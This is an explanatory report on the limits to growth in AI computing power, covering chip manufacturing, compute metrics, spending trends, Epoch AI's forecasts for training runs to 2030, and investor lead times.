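# Limits on the growth of AI computing power: chips, electricity, capital and the lessons of the dot-com bust

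## How AI computing power is counted and how fast it is growing

Today's AI models are very large mathematical functions, and specialised chips do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to build and run them. *Compute* means both this computing power and the chips that supply it. Companies need compute for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from larger AI supercomputers, which by 2025 held more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

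### From wafer to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips and nearly always have Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. In advanced packaging, the final step, TSMC joins the dies and memory into a single unit, mainly by a process called CoWoS. Buyers call this unit an AI chip.

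A server holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Switches and cables link the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The data centre cools the servers and distributes power from the grid or on-site generators. At full load one recent chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases are the main public source on AI hardware, describes this chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and notes that output can grow only as fast as its slowest part.

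### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At a third of that peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about three months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

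Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, a chip uses for each number. Halving it roughly doubles the speed. Over the past decade, developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so counting them in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 is more useful than a plain count. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 as about two and a half.

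These are theoretical speeds, and real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The difference is large for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index behind the first number estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each carries a context of 262,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word). On that measure, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight of the older H200s. But in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. The jump will not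 recur soon, because Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

Gigawatts measure how much electricity a site can draw at one moment; one gigawatt is a billion watts. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too. Amazon's campus for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or some 1,600 watts each. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1,900 watts to about 1,100 in two years,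 which is why a company's compute can quadruple while its power supply triples.

### Spending and price-performance

How much compute buyers add each year depends on how much they spend and on how much computing power a dollar of hardware buys, which is its price-performance:

**growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance**

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that AI spending is growing about 70% a year, based on the capital expenditure of hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners, and that the compute each dollar buys has historically grown about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute bought each year should be about 2.2 times the previous year's (1.7 × 1.3). If spending stayed flat, better chips would still raise the compute bought each year by about 30%.

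Measured growth has been faster than that. Buyers installed about 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip sales table, published in January 2026, shows that the difference came mainly from a faster fall in prices. Spending on chips with listed prices rose from about $24 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to about $42 billion in the second quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.75, which is close to the trend. The average price of an H100-equivalent fell from about $22,600 to about $13,900 over the same period, so a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute, rather than 1.3 times as much. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.8-fold growth.

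Much of that fall came from Nvidia's move to a new generation of chips. An H100 cost about $25,000. Its successor, the B200, cost about $37,000 but did two and a half times the work, so it cost under $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Google and Amazon also installed more chips of their own design, which they get without paying Nvidia's margin. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs the company about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100.

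The 30% is a long-run average, and recent improvement has been faster. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate from August 2026 that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the formula gives 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5-fold. It is unclear which rate is the better guide to the next few years. Each new chip generation brings a large gain at once and then none until the next, and lower precision, which supplied part of the past decade's improvement, can add little more.

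### Four growth rates

People who say that AI compute is growing several-fold a year may have any of four quantities in mind.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5-fold a year | since 2020 |
| Compute used by one leading developer, OpenAI | about 4-fold a year | 2024 and 2025 |
| The world's stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | about 3-fold, then 2.6-fold | 2025; mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
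| New capacity sold each quarter | roughly 6-fold, then 2.5-fold a year | 2023; since 2024 |

The differences between these rates compound quickly. Over five years, a quantity that grows 5-fold a year increases about 3,100-fold, while one that grows 2.5-fold a year increases about 100-fold.

The figure for training runs covers frontier language models, the most capable of their time, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 4-fold to 6-fold. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of that growth to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. The evidence is thinner for recent models because Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

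OpenAI's compute covers research and inference as well as training runs. In 2025 the company split it about evenly between research and development and serving its users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had between 1.25 million and 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, a range too wide to support a growth figure more precise than "about 4-fold". In May 2026 Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth for another year.

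Epoch AI counts the world's stock of AI computing power by adding up all the chips that designers have sold. It does not subtract retired chips, which make little difference while the total is growing so fast. New capacity is the amount sales add to the stock each quarter. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, during the rush for H100s that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, still often repeated, averages that rush with the calmer period after it. Because the stock was so small when the rush began, it kept growing faster than sales for a while, but its growth rate has since fallen almost to that of sales.

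Growth in sales may have slowed a little further, though Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. A pause between chip generations could explain the slowdown, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Shipments of Google's chips, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count.

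The computing power used by training runs and leading developers can grow faster than the world's supply only for a time. A developer can do this by taking a larger share of existing chips. Suppose a company holds a tenth of the world's compute and quadruples it every year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, and in about five years it would need every AI chip on Earth. The compute used in a training run can also grow faster than its developer's fleet if the run occupies more of the fleet or lasts longer, but both have limits. Heffernan puts the growth in the length of runs at about 1.5-fold a year, at which pace a three-month run becomes a year-long one in under four years. Once developers reach these limits, frontier compute can grow only as fast as chip production and data-centre construction allow.

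### How much AI compute exists

Epoch AI's sales table adds up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025. By the end of that year, chip designers had sold about 20 million. Epoch's newest growth figure, 2.6-fold over the twelve months from mid-2025, brings the total to about 33 million by mid-2026. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. It reports an Epoch AI survey of more than 60 very large sites, which came to 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. But the survey included sites still under construction, so the 27% may not be a like-for-like comparison, and 33 million is the safer figure. That figure is also rough, because the high end of most of Epoch AI's estimates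 for individual chips is about twice the low end.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running by then; if it takes six, about 12 million were. At OpenAI's figure of 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, the 33 million of mid-2026 would draw about 36 gigawatts if all were running.

### Why compute matters

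More compute has improved models mainly by letting developers train larger models on more data, which has reduced errors at a fairly regular rate as models have grown. Developers also use compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with final training runs using less. After training, a model often gives a better answer to a hard problem if it can use more computation. Better methods have also contributed a great deal, so capability does not rise in fixed proportion to compute, and a slowdown in compute growth need not mean an equal slowdown in capability.

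Compute can keep growing at these rates only if the supply of chips, memory, electricity, buildings and money grows too. Which of them will run short first, and does it matter?

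## The case that chips and power allow growth to continue to 2030

The most detailed argument that supply will hold out until 2030 is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade if developers kept increasing training compute about 4-fold a year, the rate at the time, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 in 2023 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), which was itself about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019 (about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP).

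Two years later, the largest known run is close to the forecast's path. The forecast started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth at the assumed rate gives about 6 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026, and in July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. This match supports the forecast less than it seems to, because xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025, when the trend was still well below it, and no larger run has come to light since. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in very large runs: developers had to wait for data centres with enough chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a further 400-fold increase from Grok 4, or roughly 4-fold a year.

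Epoch AI examined four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency (delays that extra chips cannot remove). For each, it gave a range it thought 80% likely to contain the true figure.

| Limit | What one run could use, or would face, in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
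| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delays of at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is well below Epoch AI's range for latency and within its ranges for power, chips and data. The low ends of those three ranges are below that figure, so even by Epoch AI's estimates, any of them could stop growth early. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

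### Power for one run

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. At about 1,700 watts per H100, counting servers, network and cooling, the cluster needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. On the same equipment and schedule it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a tenth of all US generating capacity. Epoch AI divided this figure by 24, the product of three improvements it expected by 2030:

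- Chips would do four times as much arithmetic per watt, since their efficiency had risen about 28% a year since 2010.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for roughly another doubling.
- Runs would last three times as long, or about seven months, since their length had been growing 20% a year. A longer run needs fewer chips at any one time.

**27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts**

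One developer could probably get 6 gigawatts by 2030, though the margin is thin. Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centres to grow about 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 and leave 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts, but the range around that estimate is wide.

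Epoch AI based its estimate of this supply on what utilities and analysts already expected, but developers could pay for more. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024. Building gas plants to power it and running them for the length of a training run would have added about 20% to that cost. By 2030 they would add about 40%, because compute per dollar is rising faster than compute per watt. On these figures, developers can afford the plants, and the harder problem is the time it takes to build them and connect them to the grid.

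Longer training runs look the least certain of the three improvements. Efficiency is on course, as OpenAI's disclosed figures imply that compute per watt rose by about 30% a year between 2023 and 2025. Developers have also begun training in 8-bit precision, though it may not give a full doubling in practice. But run lengths had settled at around two months, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later and finished at the same time. Competition also pushes companies to release models sooner than that.

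If the 2030 run lasted no longer than Llama's 72 days, it would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. Developers might accept smaller runs rather than supply that much power. Longer runs have supplied about a third of past growth in compute, so Epoch AI has warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

A second calculation, a year after the first, allowed for this. Epoch AI made it with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple formula:

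**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)**

At past rates, this gives growth in power of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year, close to what Epoch AI had measured. For the years to 2030, EPRI and Epoch AI kept the growth in compute at about 4.2-fold a year but cut the growth in run length to between 10% and 20%. They assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year, including the gain from moving to 8-bit numbers. The power for the largest run then grows 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year and reaches 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. *AI in 2030* gives about 10 gigawatts by extending the past growth in power directly.

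The 2024 estimate of 6 gigawatts is therefore towards the low end of later estimates. Expected supply has also risen: EPRI and Epoch AI thought US AI data centres could have more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from 30 in the earlier report. If one training run could still use about 26% of the total, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it would have about 13 gigawatts. But the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts is a forecast of demand. EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and Epoch AI cautioned in its own summary that such growth might not be feasible by 2030, particularly at the upper end.

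EPRI points out that the three terms in the formula also affect one another. A developer that cannot lengthen its runs may build a larger cluster, which raises the demand for power, or may accept less compute. More efficient chips may lead developers to train larger models instead of saving electricity. Multiplying separate trends gives a reasonable central estimate, but it is a poor guide to what happens when one of the trends stops holding.

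### Training at several sites

Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that sites for a 1-gigawatt data centre existed but that one for 5 gigawatts would be hard to find. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI thought the chips and the money would probably be available but the power would be difficult to obtain.

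Developers can ease this limit by dividing a training run among sites in different parts of the grid. A model learns from its data in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors, and make the adjustment before starting the next batch. Several sites can each keep a full copy of the model and process part of the same batch, so they need to communicate only once per batch, to combine their gradients and update their copies. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, and Nvidia has tested the method between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

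In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov imagined a 10-gigawatt training run split among data centres beside 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern half of the United States. Each plant would have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometre optical fibre network would join the sites. The chips would take about 5 seconds to process each batch. Over links of 6 petabits per second, the sites could then exchange gradients for a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 220 milliseconds, including the 24 milliseconds a signal needs to travel the length of the network. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

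With the hardware of 2025, this network could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is a quarter of the run that Epoch AI expected from 6 gigawatts in its 2024 forecast. The forecast assumed chips more than twice as efficient, running for seven months at about 40% of their peak speed instead of 30%. Much of the case for growth to 2030 therefore depends on improvements that had not yet been made in 2025.

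Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total chips or electricity it needs, so it eases only the local limit. It also adds links that can fail and requires the developer to obtain permits in several states. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build single sites as large as they can before they split runs. Microsoft and Google are preparing to do both. They are building linked data centres of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

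### Chips for one run

A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 16 million H100s operating at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI described this as almost 20 million. It assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need close to 100 million H100-equivalents.

If growth continued, a single training run in 2030 would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, while analysts expected Nvidia to ship only 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by how quickly advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory could expand. It did not expect wafers to be the constraint, because 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process. Newer chips would also be faster. In Epoch's median projection, a single run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents,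 enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That ceiling would rise about tenfold if TSMC gave all its most advanced capacity to AI chips.

Supply has since grown so quickly that the chip requirement looks modest. The stock is expected to reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including about 30 million sold that year. If annual sales then stayed flat, the stock would still reach about 140 million by the end of 2029, and the required 16 million would be about a ninth of it.

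A ninth of the world's chips is still a large share for one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its work, including serving users. *AI in 2030* puts a frontier training run at only about 2.5% of installed capacity. Epoch AI's 2024 model allowed 26%, because it assumed that the leading company would have a third of the world's chips and use 80% of them for a single run. No developer is known to have come near that. A 2030 run would need a much smaller share if chip sales keep growing, but if they stall, a developer could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only by taking chips away from customers and experiments. If runs still last two months, the number of chips needed triples to about 48 million.

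### The latency wall

Adding chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely, because some steps must wait for others. The model must learn from one batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, once forwards to produce an output and once backwards to calculate the gradient. Epoch AI counted four large matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, eight in all. On the hardware it examined, each multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds, and the chips in a server needed another 9.2 microseconds to share the result. Each batch therefore takes about 110 microseconds per layer.

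**shortest possible run = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches**

These delays hardly matter at today's scale. But larger models have more layers, and developers train them on more data, which usually means more batches. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained in batches of 60 million tokens with a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. By the scaling rules Epoch AI used, the model would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second. Training would need about 230 million batches, one after another, which would take about nine months. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger one could not finish within those nine months.

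In practice, a model this large would have to run on many servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside them. With a more realistic 400 microseconds per layer, the largest nine-month run falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 35 times the size of the run forecast for 2030.

Developers could raise this limit by using larger, and therefore fewer, batches, though beyond the critical batch size the extra data in each batch adds little. Epoch AI thought larger models might allow larger batches, which would raise the limit about tenfold. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, but there is little research on how well they would perform.

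Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled these constraints more fully and found that they take effect at a smaller scale. In a three-month run using H100s and the ordinary networks of the time, chips would start to lose significant working time above about 10²⁸ FLOP, because data could not reach them fast enough. Already available high-bandwidth links would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, a run would be infeasible even at low efficiency. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore remains possible, but developers would need the better networks to keep their chips as busy as Epoch AI's power and chip calculations require.

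### Data

Data is the most uncertain of the four limits. By 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens of text, while the indexed web had about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. Under the common Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer uses about 20 tokens for each parameter, so about 30 times as much data supports a model 30 times as large and a training run with 900 times as much computation. This caps a run on web text alone at about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the 2030 forecast.

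To go further, developers need other data. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could each add about as much as text, which would allow runs ten times larger, but it is unclear how much models would learn about reasoning from them. Developers can also generate data with AI models. Epoch AI left this out of its range in 2024 because there was little evidence for it, but it has since become an important part of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is thought to have used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to train its reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens as it worked on them. *AI in 2030* therefore treats the exhaustion of public text, which could happen before 2027, as a problem developers can get around.

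The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) warns that errors may build up over successive generations of models in areas that are hard to check, such as strategic planning. A shortage of data could therefore make extra compute less useful in some fields even as training runs grow.

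### The condition that investors pay

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or about half that if the run lasted six months. It thought this spending was plausible because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and AI that could do even part of their work would be worth trillions. But its report did not examine investors' willingness to pay in detail.

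Later work has kept this condition. *AI in 2030* projects a run half as large, about 10²⁹ FLOP, on a cluster that would also cost about $200 billion. It treats limits on data, chips, power and latency as surmountable and investment as the largest uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from more than 100 experts, judge that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030. They think the US power build-out is probably enough for training runs of about 10 gigawatts, and that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest runs from growing at current rates "if investment is sustained". Their headline figure, a 125-fold increase by 2030, is more cautious than Epoch AI's and would give about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if measured from Grok 4. They also list a gap in the evidence on whether energy, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace.

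The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030* and co-wrote the EPRI paper, and Bengio and colleagues rely on its work for their judgement on chips. An error in Epoch AI's method could therefore affect all of them. Epoch AI says it chose the inputs to its 2024 model partly from evidence and partly from guesses and intuition. Most of those inputs are extrapolated from past growth rates.

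The calculations suggest that neither physics nor a fixed stock of resources rules out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP this decade. They are much weaker evidence that a company will choose to carry one out, since developers may find a better use for the same chips or fail to raise the money. They also don't show that growth could continue at this pace for long afterwards. EPRI notes that power demand and hardware costs for the largest runs are each roughly doubling every year, which would multiply both by about 1,000 in a decade. It expects growth in training compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s" unless AI transforms the economy first.

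## The case that growth in computing power will soon slow

Some analysts expect growth to slow long before chips or power run out, because larger projects take longer and cost more than investors will risk. They expect compute to keep growing, but at between 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold a year instead of about 4-fold. People have made such forecasts before, and the best-known of them proved wrong.

### The slowdown forecast in 2022

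In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that the previous decade's growth in AI computing power could not last much longer and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, an increase of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET gave three reasons why this growth had to end: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors.

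Growth continued at almost the same rate, about 5-fold a year, because developers spent more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Chip supply rose as spending did, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 alone. Better networks let developers train on 100,000 chips at once.

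CSET identified real constraints but mistakenly judged the cost of training against the budgets of its time, before ChatGPT showed that people would pay for the results. It also worried that a few organisations with very large budgets would dominate the field, which is roughly what happened.

A later forecast, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, depended on the assumption that developers would find no efficient way to split a training run among several data centres. A reader objected that Google had already trained Gemini across several data centres.

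### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that investors will refuse to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, though a company could in principle order one. Nobody knows what the extra compute would earn, and an overestimate would waste hundreds of billions of dollars. Edelman and Ho think investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

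Each of those decisions has to wait for the lead time, the period between planning a project and deploying the model it produces. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger, because a bigger project needs things that nobody has built yet:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
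| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a fab (chip factory) significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho use the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It follows from the lead time growing by four to five years as spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps. The shorter lead times come from ordinary purchases. Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips a few days ahead at most, and Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Upgrading a fab takes longer because ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the owner then has to install them and bring production up to a good yield. TSMC expected to spend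 about three years building its Arizona fab, and permits can add more time.

By one estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The same analysis found that lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035.

It may seem odd that a year per tenfold step causes a five-year delay, when $15 billion to $1 trillion is fewer than two such steps. The reason is that investors wait again at every stage, and each wait postpones all the later ones. A simple calculation gives nearly the same dates. Suppose that investors fund growth in stages of 2.2-fold, that a stage takes one year today, and that stages lengthen by a year for every tenfold increase in the stock:

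| Compute stock | Years to reach it if stages stay at one year | Years to reach it if stages lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 2.3 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 4.0 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 6.1 |
| $773 billion | 5 | 8.4 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 9.3 |

If the projection starts in mid-2025, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in late 2034 instead of late 2030. Little of that delay appears in the first two or three years.

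Edelman and Ho were unsure how large the effect would be. They thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which in the same simple calculation would bring the cluster forward to about 2032. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. A developer can apply for permits before it has the funding, and a government could pay to speed up a project if it wanted to badly enough. Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for deployment. Edelman and Ho still expected a slowdown, and said they were confident about the direction of the effect.

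So far OpenAI's spending has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's reported cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase. The $50 billion planned for 2026 is triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI seems to be carrying out the plan. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's spending surged in the second half of the year and that it is on course to burn $45 billion in cash. That is about 80% more than it had earlier expected, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is only indirect evidence about compute, because it also depends on revenue and other costs.

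Anthropic's compute bill grew even faster. It rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and its second-quarter bill was four times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

The lead-time argument is probably weakest in assuming that investors must wait for a new cluster before they can judge its returns. Developers sell models continuously, and they can learn a good deal about demand for the next chips from sales on the chips they already have. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic raised its minimum purchase commitments from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion, long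 before most of that capacity would exist. OpenAI has also committed early. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports a lease for more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

The lead times look about right. Anthropic was buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which fits the estimate for an ordinary data centre, and some of its contracts for Google's chips are for deliveries between 2028 and 2031. Waiting for data centres is also one reason the largest training runs paused after Grok 4. 2026 is an early test, because companies decided in 2024 and 2025 to fund much of this year's compute. The longest delays in the table apply to new fabs, which developers will need only at several times today's scale.

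### Headroom

A company can get computing power almost immediately by renting a data centre that someone else has already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its compute bill for 2025. By the time of its share offering, the contract had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

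Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this kind of growth can last only while the leading developers have headroom, meaning compute in other hands that they could still take over. In September Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running in the world by then:

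| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

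Together they had about 38% of the world total, or about half if the lower estimate of 12 million is used. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google allots about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics account for much of the rest.

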